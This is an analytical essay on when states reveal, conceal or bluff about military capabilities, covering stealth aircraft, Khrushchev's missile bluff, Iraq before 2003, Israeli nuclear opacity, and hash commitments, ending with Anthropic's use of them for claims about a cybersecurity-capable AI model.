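The B-1 bomber's designers built it to fly into the Soviet Union at very low altitude, beneath most radar. American strategists expected it to keep the Soviet government spending on air defence, because the Soviets had long done so. From 1945 to the early 1960s they spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons, and later it still took about 15 per cent of their military budget. In 1987 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, claimed that American bombers' ability to penetrate Soviet airspace had already forced the Soviets to spend the equivalent of more than $120 billion on strategic air defence.

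The Soviet government's strong attachment to air defence made the plan plausible, but it also makes the plan's effect hard to measure. The Soviets would probably have spent heavily without the B-1, and they already had to worry about low-flying B-52s. President Carter's administration cancelled the B-1 in 1977 and President Reagan revived it in 1981, which offers a possible test. If Soviet spending on low-altitude defences had slowed after the cancellation and picked up after the revival, the B-1 would be a likely cause. Mahnken does not give figures that would show this.

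The Pentagon's unveiling of the F-117 in 1988 cannot have caused the 8 per cent annual increase, because the increase followed the aircraft's deployment in 1983. A more plausible cause is a statement in August 1980 by Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, that the United States was developing a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". But Moscow had other sources. *Aviation Week* had reported in June 1975 that the Pentagon was paying for studies of an aircraft that could evade radar, and Soviet spies were pursuing the same subject. Mahnken's figure also does not separate the Soviet response to the F-117 from the response to the B-1 and new cruise missiles, which the Soviets were facing as well.

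Brown's statement was aimed at Americans as well as Moscow. He made it partly to deflect criticism of the decision to cancel the B-1, and the F-117 would soon need budgets too large to hide. Reagan's officials accused Carter's of announcing stealth before an election for political gain, then waited until just after the 1988 election to show the aircraft. They had already given up a chance to use it in the 1986 American raid on Libya, because Weinberger did not want to reveal that it existed.

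The Americans had good evidence about how the Soviets could respond to stealth aircraft. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. A 1985 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. Stealth was therefore safer to reveal than most secrets by Green and Long's two variables, uniqueness and the rival's ability to respond. This evidence does not show that revealing stealth changed Soviet behaviour.

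The B-2 adds little on that point. The Pentagon displayed it twelve days after the F-117, and the Soviet Union ended about three years later. Soviet intelligence had also known something about the bomber for years. In 1981 the FBI discovered that an engineer at the contractor Hughes had sold the Soviets information about its radar. The air force published the programme's cost in 1986 because of pressure from Congress, not to influence Moscow.

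The Homing Overlay Experiment comes closest to a deliberate signal, but it was partly a fraud. Its interceptor had to hit a ballistic missile's warhead as the warhead re-entered the atmosphere. The directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came near it, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. In the first three tests the interceptor missed by too much for the trick to be worth trying. For the fourth, in June 1984, the directors removed the explosives but illuminated the target so the interceptor's sensors could find it more easily, and the interceptor hit it. The Pentagon abandoned the deception programme, partly because discovery would have damaged the Soviet belief in American technical superiority that it was meant to exploit.

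Mahnken then cites Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who recalled that Soviet leaders thought American technology "had scored again" and took the threat seriously. But Dobrynin was describing their reaction to what Reagan had said about missile defence. Reagan announced his programme in March 1983, more than a year before the only successful test. The leaders might have been just as worried if the fourth interceptor had missed too.

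The best evidence that American programmes could steer Soviet spending comes from an earlier case, which Mahnken mentions only briefly. The Soviets developed two very expensive weapons, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile, in response to American plans for aircraft that flew very high and fast. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft. Its bombers flew low instead, and neither Soviet weapon was well suited to stopping them. The American plans explain why the Soviets bought these particular weapons, whereas a general habit of spending on air defence would not. This does not mean that anyone in Washington intended the result.

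Even a proven effect on Soviet budgets would not prove deterrence. A government might buy more radar because it feared American bombers and still be just as willing to start a war. It might also divert money from its own offensive weapons, as American strategists hoped. Mahnken warns that the United States could afford this competition because the Soviet economy was much smaller. He argues that the United States would need to provoke responses from China that cost China considerably more than they cost the United States.

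He also argues that a state loses less by revealing a weapon if its successor is nearly ready, because the state can switch to the successor by the time a rival has countered the current weapon. By the same reasoning, a government might show off a technology that is becoming obsolete or that its own engineers have abandoned, and let rivals spend money defending against it.

### Revealing a capability in a crisis

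In a crisis, a government has less time and a more specific aim, which is to make its rival back down. Jensen studies the choice of whether to reveal a hidden weapon with a formal model of two long-term rivals, an aggressor and a defender. Each sees the other's gain as its own loss, and neither knows exactly how strong or determined the other is. Revealing the weapon changes the rival's estimate of how a war would go. Jensen sets out the model in words rather than equations, which makes it hard to check how far the results depend on its assumptions.

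This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the basic mechanism. Suppose an aggressor values a disputed territory at 100 and expects losses of 40 from a war, whether or not he wins. If he thinks he has a 0.6 chance of winning, he expects to gain 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20 by fighting. The defender then reveals a weapon that lowers this chance to 0.3. The aggressor's expected result falls to 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10, so he will back down if he can do so without losing anything.

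In one of Jensen's three situations, the revealing state is much stronger than its rival, but the rival acts as if it did not know this. Revealing a capability can then replace a larger show of force. Jensen imagines China surrounding Taiwan with ships and aircraft, and the United States responding by revealing a secret capability instead of sending more forces. This works only if Chinese intelligence notices the capability and Chinese leaders draw the intended conclusion, so the United States would need to support the reveal with diplomacy and other messages.

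Revealing a capability can also help when two rivals are about equally strong and one is taking reckless risks. Jensen refers here to prospect theory, the psychological idea that people gamble more when they think they are losing. A leader in economic or political trouble at home might do this. The other side could reveal a weapon to show him that his chances are worse than he thinks, and gain time for negotiation. By the same theory, however, learning that he is even further behind might make him gamble more.

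Finally, a state whose forces have performed badly in another war can reveal a new weapon to give rivals a reason to raise their lowered opinion of its strength. Jensen expects Russia to show off more new weapons than the United States in the coming years because the Russian army has performed badly in Ukraine. But such a state also has an unusually strong reason to bluff, so rivals should want better evidence from it than from a state whose forces have just done well.

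Jensen's historical examples come from Mahnken and from Green and Long, whose main interest is peacetime competition, while his crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea are hypothetical. The three situations are therefore deductions from a model, not findings about what has worked. Jensen warns that unless Washington improves its planning and intelligence, a reveal may fail or have unintended consequences. He also warns that officials who exaggerate threats may press for a reveal too early, which could escalate the crisis or give the enemy time to prepare a counter.

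In 1982 the US Air Force's director of plans asked the RAND Corporation whether the United States could strengthen deterrence, particularly in a crisis, by revealing hidden capabilities. Lewis, a RAND analyst, studied only the release of authentic information, which excluded rigged tests. He concluded that the benefits of such a reveal would seldom, if ever, outweigh the drawbacks. Jensen writes that earlier research had left open whether revealing weapons in a crisis is useful, but Lewis had already considered that question.

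Lewis's most important objection is that governments get into crises for political reasons. In the invented example, suppose the aggressor's payoff from backing down is −30 because he might lose power at home. After the reveal he expects −10 from fighting, so he still fights. The defender has changed his estimate of the military balance, as it hoped, but has given away its secret without deterring him.

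He also doubts that the message would reach the right people intact. Technical experts on a rival's intelligence and operational staffs would usually be the first to understand a new sensor or jamming device, but political leaders decide whether to go to war. Those leaders already receive many alarming reports from officials who want money for their own programmes. The news might lose its force as it passed through several such offices. Like Long, he adds that the rival could later counter the weapon and reopen the dispute.

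Lewis thinks a reveal can be decisive only if the rival had no idea the weapon was coming and its effect is startling enough to shake political leaders. The revealing state must also be confident that the secret has held and that the rival will react as intended. He can think of only one weapon in modern history that came close, the atomic bomb, and even then Stalin pretended to be unimpressed until the Soviet Union had its own.

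In one of Lewis's hypothetical examples, the United States has made a breakthrough that lets it find every submarine at sea. It could have proved this by dropping a sonar buoy over each deployed Soviet submarine at the same moment. The demonstration would have been extremely convincing, since only a navy that knew where the submarines were could have done it. But convincing the Soviet Union could itself have been dangerous, and Lewis thinks the harm from the Soviet reaction might well have outweighed the gain.

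Lewis sees more promise in occasional peacetime disclosures, though not as a way to reverse a decision for war. If American weapons had surprised Soviet planners a few times, the planners might start to worry about what else they had missed, and their leaders might trust favourable estimates less. The disclosures would have to be sparing, because a rival that came to see the United States as a habitual schemer would stop paying attention. Mahnken, writing three decades later, agrees that revealing a capability is likely to work better in peacetime than in a crisis, for much the same political reason.

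Although Jensen and Lewis reach different conclusions, both think that a reveal fails if the rival's leaders do not understand it. They differ mainly on how much a better understanding of the military balance would change those leaders' decisions. Lewis has the stronger argument where a leader fears the consequences of retreat more than defeat, while Jensen is more persuasive where the rival has misjudged who is stronger and can still back down without serious consequences.

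### Whether giving up a secret is a costly signal

Whitman Cobb (2025), in *Costly Signals in Space*, describes the strategic declassification of space capabilities as a new form of costly signal. A government that declassifies a capability takes on bureaucratic and operational burdens and makes it easier for adversaries to develop countermeasures. She argues that accepting these drawbacks shows the government is serious and makes its deterrent threats more credible.

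A rival can't use the sacrifice of secrecy to tell real holders of a capability from pretenders. Suppose again that being believed is worth 10, that preparing an announcement reduces anyone's gain by 1, and that countermeasures against a revealed capability reduce its owner's gain by 8. The real holder gains 10 − 1 − 8 = 1 by announcing. A pretender has no capability to expose, so it gains more, 10 − 1 = 9. The rival learns nothing from the holder's sacrifice because it can't tell whether there was one. Test results that others could observe would persuade the rival, but they would be just as persuasive if releasing them involved no sacrifice.

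Whitman Cobb's claim, however, is mainly about resolve. Suppose everyone already knows that two governments have similar secret weapons, and that disclosing the details would make a weapon worth 8 units less in a war. A resolute government that expects to fight with probability 0.5 has an expected loss of 4 from disclosing. An irresolute government that puts the probability at only 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.8. The government that loses least by disclosing is therefore one that never intends to use its weapon.

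Disclosure could still be informative if the two governments gained different amounts from it. The irresolute government would stay silent if it cared so little about the dispute that being thought resolute was worth less than 0.8 to it. But if being thought resolute was worth 3 to it and 10 to the resolute government, both would disclose, with net gains of 2.2 and 6, and a rival could not tell them apart. Disclosure does carry the costs that Whitman Cobb describes, but a rival cannot tell from those costs alone which government is willing to fight.

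Her other mechanism is more promising. She argues that greater openness about space programmes would give citizens enough knowledge to punish leaders who broke public commitments. Scholars call these political penalties audience costs, and they would fall on leaders who bluffed about their resolve and had to back down. They depend on the leader making a clear promise and on voters caring about it, so disclosure without a promise would not create them.

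Researchers disagree about why more familiar signals, such as visible mobilisations and shows of force, make threats more credible. Post and Sechser's *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* describes two explanations. The signals may make it politically harder for a government to back down, or they may strengthen its military position. Disclosing a secret capability cannot work in the second way, because it usually slightly weakens the government's real military position. At most, it changes the rival's estimate of that position.

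In 2014 the US Air Force declassified the existence of satellites that watch other satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the rotation of the earth. According to Mahnken, it did so partly to deter malicious acts against American satellites. A rival that had hoped to interfere with one unnoticed would now have to consider that the Americans might be watching. Other countries can also track objects in that orbit, so they did not have to rely entirely on the air force's word. They could confirm that the surveillance satellites were there, but not how much the satellites could detect.

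## The case for leaving rivals in doubt

Some states go further and leave rivals in doubt about whether a capability exists at all. Supporters of this policy of deliberate ambiguity argue that doubt can deter at less cost than weapons, and that it spares a state the sanctions or attack that open possession might bring. The policy also lets a weak state appear strong.

Suppose a government would gain 20 by attacking an unarmed neighbour and lose 60 by attacking an armed one. If p is the probability that the neighbour is armed, the attacker expects 20(1 − p) − 60p, which is negative once p is above 0.25. The neighbour can therefore deter an attack by keeping its rival from becoming more than 75 per cent sure that it is unarmed, even if it convinces no one that it has weapons.

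### A model of doubt as a substitute for weapons

In an earlier model by Joel Sobel, states could not change how strong they were. Ambiguity helped weak states and hurt strong ones because it stopped the strong from taking advantage of the weak. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) let the weak state decide whether to arm, and find that the strong state may then benefit from ambiguity too.

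The game has a big power with advanced weapons and a small power that starts without them. The small power's leader decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. The big power cannot see whether he tried or whether he succeeded. The leader then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes in this model. The big power then decides whether to attack.

Neither side is sure what the other wants. The big power may be a dove, which would not attack even an unarmed state, a hawk, which would attack even an armed one, or an opportunist, which would attack a state it knew was unarmed but not one where it found weapons. The small power's leader is probably normal but has a small chance of being "crazy", Baliga and Sjöström's label for a leader who might, for example, share his weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can tell whether he has weapons but not what kind of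 leader he is.

Both armed and unarmed leaders may have reason to refuse weapons inspections. An unarmed leader refuses because an inspection would show opportunists that they could attack him safely. An armed leader may refuse because he fears that a big power would take a display of weapons as a sign that he is crazy, and attack him for that reason. The big power might draw this conclusion because a crazy leader values his weapons more than a normal one does, and so has more to gain from showing them if that would prevent an attack. The unravelling argument holds that armed leaders should invite inspectors in, so anyone who refuses reveals that he is unarmed. That inference fails if armed leaders refuse because they fear being attacked as crazy.

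The model always has one equilibrium in which the small power's weapons stay hidden and another in which the big power always learns the truth. This example uses invented numbers in Baliga and Sjöström's formulas. The big power's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and 7, and it loses 10 if its victim is armed. If it leaves an armed state alone, it loses 2 if that state's leader is normal and 20 if he is crazy, and one leader in ten is crazy. The small power loses 10 if it is attacked while unarmed and 2 if it is attacked while armed. A weapons programme costs 2.56 and succeeds four times in five.

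| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a normal leader tries to arm | 1 | 0.52 |
| Chance that the small power has weapons | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Chance that the big power attacks if the small power is unarmed | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Chance that the big power attacks if the small power is armed | 0.07 | 0.40 |

Under full disclosure, unarmed leaders are in much more danger than armed ones, so every leader tries to arm. Under full ambiguity, doubt gives unarmed leaders some protection, and a normal leader tries to arm only about half the time. With these numbers, every kind of big power prefers ambiguity, even opportunists, although they sometimes attack an armed state by mistake or spare an unarmed one.

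Ambiguity does not always benefit the small power. In this example, it leaves a normal leader slightly worse off, because opportunists sometimes attack him when knowing about his weapons would have deterred them. Admitting inspectors would not help him, since the big power would then think he was crazy.

The result depends on the cost of the programme. With these numbers, every kind of big power prefers ambiguity if the programme costs between about 2.3 and 3.1. If it costs much more, a normal leader would not arm even under full disclosure, so the big power has no reason to tolerate doubt. If it costs less than about 1.1, the leader tries to arm anyway, so ambiguity prevents nothing.

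At some intermediate costs, the big power's words can also influence the small power, which is one exception to the rule that cheap talk gives an adversary no information. Opportunists demand inspections, while doves and hawks both use conciliatory language, hoping the small power will not arm. This language reassures the small power only if hawks are rare enough compared with doves.

Doubt deters opportunists in the model only because some leaders who refuse inspection do have weapons. If none did, opportunists would attack every state that refused. The model also treats the big power's arsenal as fixed, so it cannot show whether doubt about a rival's weapons might lead the big power to build more. And it includes only one big power, with the case of several left for later work. Both omissions matter for the two best-known historical examples.

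### Khrushchev's missile bluff

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real and observable by other countries, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, used them to support claims about a missile force that hardly existed.

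CIA (1960) analysts noticed that Khrushchev chose his early words with some care. In 1957 he claimed to have outstripped the Americans in developing ICBMs, but when he described the threat to the United States he added submarine missiles and "other means". He later became bolder. On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", as quoted in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975). The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that he also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Soviets had four ICBM launchers in mid-1960 and the same number in mid-1961.

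A CIA paper of June 1959 accepted the claim of mass production as fact. The Americans had few ways to check it, because Soviet security kept foreigners out of most of the country and Western agencies had no well-placed spies in the missile programme. The claim also suited some Americans. Kennedy (1958) warned in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* of a dangerous gap between the two countries' missile forces, likely to be most critical between 1960 and 1964. The US Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles, consistently produced some of the highest estimates.

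Some evidence pointed the other way. In November 1958 a panel of experts advising the CIA expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, it learned of only 15. It concluded that the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace, but still thought they could have as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. Because the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, the American agencies assumed they would deploy it in large numbers. But the SS-6 was a poor weapon because it was huge, needed elaborate support facilities, and could not be kept fuelled for long.

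The declassified estimates show that the agencies were slow to lower their forecasts. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the August 1960 forecasts for mid-1961, and Parkinson and Potter give the actual numbers.

| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, main estimate | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
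| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | – | 200 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | – | 700 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 (in September) | – | 75–125 |
| Actual number | 4 | 38 | 91 |

By the spring of 1960 a working group had examined about 95 places where the Soviets might have been deploying ICBMs. It could confirm only one, the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no sign of work on that scale. The Air Force replied that American spy planes had not photographed most of the Soviet Union. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the Americans had to prove a negative, which would take photographs of every likely launch site.

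On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the flights over their territory ended. In August a satellite from the secret CORONA programme returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were crude, but they soon improved and covered far more ground. In the spring of 1961 Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax, but that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles.

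The September estimate, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), attributed the low number to a decision Soviet leaders made in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. The Air Force dissented and put the number of launchers in mid-1961 at about 50. But the Soviets did have the missiles to back their threats against Europe. The same estimate gave them 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries.

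In a speech on 21 October 1961, the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, made the American advantage public. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts. Gilpatric listed 600 heavy bombers and said that American forces could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much destructive power as the Soviets could use in striking first. He did not have to mention the satellites, so the speech could show Khrushchev that the Americans no longer believed him without revealing how they knew.

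In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric recalled that the speech was meant to convince Moscow that the United States was ready for any threat to Berlin, and to persuade NATO allies to accept a strategy that relied more on conventional forces. President Kennedy read it in advance, and his national security adviser wrote parts of it.

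### What the bluff gained

The bluff gave Khrushchev a reputation for strength while his engineers worked on better missiles. In that respect it worked as Baliga and Sjöström's model predicts, because the belief that he had missiles partly substituted for missiles he had decided not to build. It is harder to find a concession that the bluff won. In late 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to agree to a German peace treaty on his terms, but NATO held together and the deadline passed without a treaty.

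The bluff also helped justify an American build-up. Bird and Bird write that after 1957 the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959, it was ahead in ICBMs. But the missile test and Sputnik would have alarmed Americans even if Khrushchev had said nothing, and the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the crisis largely to the surge in Soviet missile and space activity that began in 1957.

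The build-up also continued after American leaders knew that the missile gap was in their favour. Gilpatric told the broadcaster WGBH that officials had reached that conclusion by February or March 1961, yet in October he announced faster deliveries of Polaris submarines and more production capacity for Minuteman missiles. He recalled that the Air Force had first asked for several thousand Minutemen and later for 2,000, partly because it did not want to fall behind the Navy, and that the administration settled on 1,000. The bluff strengthened the case for more missiles, but by 1961 the programmes had supporters with other reasons for wanting them.

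Its part in the Cuban missile crisis is also indirect. In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put medium-range missiles in Cuba. He wrote in his memoirs that his main reason was to defend Cuba against an American invasion, but that the missiles would also have evened up the balance of power. This was tempting because, according to the September 1961 estimate, the Soviets had hundreds of medium-range missiles that could not reach the United States from Soviet territory but could reach much of it from Cuba.

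Khrushchev would have been short of ICBMs even if he had never boasted about them, but in 1961 he lost the chance to keep hiding the shortage. It is therefore plausible that the exposure of his bluff contributed to his decision to deploy missiles in Cuba, though Gilpatric's recollections cannot settle whether it did. In another part of WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric called the deployment an important tactical step that would complicate American policy in NATO and Berlin, rather than a major strategic move. This was an American official's judgement of the deployment's effects, not evidence of Khrushchev's motives.

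### Iraq before 2003

Khrushchev claimed weapons he did not have. Saddam Hussein's government said it had no banned weapons, which was true by the late 1990s, but its behaviour led others to doubt the claim.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and destroy its weapons under international supervision. Iraq declared some weapons and hid others. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden and kept poor records of the destruction. It also denied until 1995 that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. Iraq later insisted that nothing was left but could not prove it. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let inspectors back in until November 2002.

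The best evidence about what Iraq had comes from the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion. Its 2004 final report is usually called the Duelfer report, after the team's head, Charles Duelfer. The team found no stockpiles, only some old chemical shells. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, but that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988. He wanted to disarm enough to end the sanctions and still keep a deterrent, and the report found that his government never resolved this contradiction.

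Saddam gave a similar explanation when the FBI agent George Piro questioned him in 2004. He said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept the inspectors out. He thought the inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to strike. Baliga and Sjöström also cite an article by Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, based on captured documents and interviews with Iraqi officials. According to Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought this might encourage Israel to attack.

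Both accounts come from prisoners looking back after the war, and Saddam had strong reason to present a disastrous policy as a calculated one. Drawing on Iraqi records, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that Iraqi leaders feared that admitting past violations would bring more punishment, and that they could not fully control subordinates who went on hiding things. In her account, creating doubt was not their main aim. Both explanations can be partly true, but if Braut-Hegghammer is right, much of Iraq's ambiguity was not a deterrent policy, and its failure is weaker evidence about whether such policies work.

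In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was restarting its nuclear programme. They had little direct evidence, but the conclusion would explain Iraq's behaviour. A government with nothing to hide seemed unlikely to endure years of sanctions when it could let inspectors in.

By then even an effort to comply could look like deception. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented an intercepted conversation to the Security Council as a sign of concealment. In it, one Iraqi commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Woods and his co-authors think this was more likely part of an attempt to make sure that Iraq was complying with the UN's demands. American analysts had seen a decade of Iraqi deceit and had no easy way to tell compliance from concealment.

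### One signal, two audiences

If Saddam did want to keep Iran guessing, he had to send a single signal to two governments that might react in opposite ways. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models this problem formally. One adversary is inclined to attack a weak state, and the other to attack a state before it finishes building up its strength. Whether ambiguity can be an equilibrium depends on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

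Suppose, as in the opening example, that Iran would attack only if it thought the chance that Iraq had weapons was below 0.25. The United States expects an invasion to cost 30 and values the removal of real weapons at 60, so it invades if it thinks the chance is above 30/60 = 0.5. If both governments make the same estimate, Iraq is safe as long as that estimate stays between 0.25 and 0.5. Now suppose that a terrorist attack leads the United States to value the removal of the weapons at 150. It then invades if it thinks the chance is above 30/150 = 0.2, so any estimate high enough to deter Iran also leads to an American invasion.

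Something like this may have happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. American leaders became much less willing to accept a small chance that a hostile government would give such weapons to terrorists. This made Iraq's ambiguity more dangerous to Iraq, even though the ambiguity had not increased.

Differences in what rivals' spies know could in principle solve the problem. Saddam would have been safe if American spies had known he had no weapons and Iranian spies had not. In *The Achilles Trap* (2024), the journalist Steve Coll argues that Saddam assumed the CIA did know, and so took the American accusations for a pretext. If so, he did not realise that Washington was receiving much the same signals as Tehran.

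### Israel's nuclear opacity

Israel is the case that supporters of ambiguity most often count as a success. Most foreign governments and analysts have believed since about 1970 that it has nuclear weapons, but it has never confirmed this. Its leaders say that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a note on a seminar at Columbia University, calls the policy particularly puzzling because a state with a deterrent would normally want its enemies to know about it.

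Israel's enemies do not seriously doubt that its nuclear weapons exist. Baliga and Sjöström quote a description of Israel's policy as a deterrent left implicit because making it explicit might invite sanctions or encourage a regional arms race. Israel wants hostile neighbours to believe it has the weapons, without forcing the United States to respond to them. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that Israel would not declare or test a weapon, and that the United States would stop pressing it to accept inspections and sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

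This arrangement avoids Saddam's problem because the Americans and Israel's neighbours can believe the same thing, as long as nobody forces the Americans to act on it. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs and details of the work there. Israel's policy survived because it depended much less on secrecy than on avoiding an official admission.

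Critics question how much the policy has deterred. Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, and Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel in 1991. Supporters answer that the Arab armies had limited aims in 1973 and that Iraq did not use its chemical warheads. But other factors, including Israel's conventional strength and its American support, could also explain that restraint. We also cannot tell from the record whether an open declaration would have deterred less.

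The historian Avner Cohen criticises opacity on different grounds, arguing in *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010) that it has prevented Israelis from debating their own nuclear policy and weakened democratic control over it. Opacity has also not ended resentment among neighbours such as Egypt, which complain that the rules against nuclear weapons do not apply to Israel. The strongest argument for the policy is therefore that it has reduced the political damage from having weapons. There is much less evidence that doubt itself has kept Israel safe.

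### Exposure and its cost

A bluff is easiest to expose when it concerns something a rival can find a way to count. Khrushchev's bluff about ICBMs lasted about four years, from 1957 until 1961, when the Americans could photograph the large launch sites that the missiles needed. Informants can also expose a bluff, but Penkovsky's reports alone did not settle the argument in Washington. A false claim about knowledge, or about something small or movable, could go undetected for much longer. In Iraq, the Americans confirmed that the stockpiles were missing only after they had occupied the country.

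A state caught lying is also less likely to be believed later when it tells the truth. Suppose an audience thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a state has forbidden weapons, and the state denies it, as an unarmed state always would. If the audience expects an armed state to lie one time in ten, the denial lowers the chance that the state is armed to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.09. If the audience has caught the state lying before and expects it to lie nine times in ten when armed, the denial lowers the chance only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.5), or about 0.47.

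In December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages stating that it had no forbidden weapons. The central claim was true, but it did little to change minds in Washington because so many of Iraq's earlier declarations had been false or incomplete. Iraq had destroyed the weapons in 1991 without witnesses, so it had no good way to prove its claim.

The Soviet Union suffered less from its loss of credibility because the Americans could now count its missiles for themselves. A declassified American estimate in the Black Vault, an online archive, put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 1,527 by October 1972. During the 1960s American analysts could see the launchers the Soviets had already built, but they had to guess how many more would follow, and they guessed too low. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes this to their failure to recognise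 how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the United States, rather than to scepticism caused by Khrushchev's bluff.

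## The case for claims that can be checked without handing over the capability

Before the 2003 invasion, Saddam believed Iraq could not convince Washington that it had disarmed without also showing Iran where to strike. The holder of a secret weapon has a similar problem, because evidence that would convince a rival usually helps the rival respond. An actor that could prove a claim while keeping everything else secret would face a less stark choice between concealing a capability and revealing it.

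In the earlier example of unravelling, on a scale from 0 to 100, a loss of 10 points from proving one's level kept everyone below 20 silent. If a better method of proof reduced the loss to 2 points, only actors below 4 would stay silent. A rival could then treat silence as a sign of weakness with some confidence. Actors with real capabilities would benefit, but those that rely on doubt, as Khrushchev did in the late 1950s, would suffer, because rivals would ask why they had not used the new method.

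Arms control specialists worked on this problem long before AI companies did. An inspector may need to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the owner will not let the inspector see the design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the sensitive measurements and shows the inspector only a green or red light, but both sides have to trust the device. In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids measuring secret design information.

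The two sides first agree on a reference warhead, such as one the inspector has picked from a deployed missile. They then send neutrons through the reference warhead and the object under test, onto separate sets of detectors. Suppose a real warhead would let 400 neutrons reach a certain detector. The owner secretly preloads that detector with 600 counts, so that it should finish on 1,000, and preloads every other detector to reach the same total. If the object is genuine, the inspector sees about 1,000 on every detector and learns nothing about the design. A fake would leave some totals too high or too low. The owner cannot preload one set of detectors to suit a fake, because the inspector decides at the last moment which set goes with which object.

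### Hash commitments and the Mythos ledger

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, or to work back from the hash to the file. An actor can therefore make a hash commitment by publishing a document's hash now and the document later. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the document has not changed.

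Suppose a navy can secretly track a rival's submarines. It could write down their positions, publish a hash of the list, and release the list once the submarines are back in port. The rival could then check it against its own logs. This would be less alarming than Lewis's idea of dropping a sonar buoy over every submarine at once, and might be almost as convincing.

The navy would have to add a long random string to its list before hashing it. Otherwise the rival, who knows where its own submarines are, could hash the likely lists and find the match on the same day. The rival also needs to see every commitment, including those the navy never opens, because a navy that could not track any submarines might publish hashes of thousands of guesses and open only the one that turned out to be right.

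Anthropic used hash commitments for a claim about an AI model. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and initially gave it only to a limited group of partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Over 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. The researchers acknowledged that withholding them made some of their claims difficult to verify.

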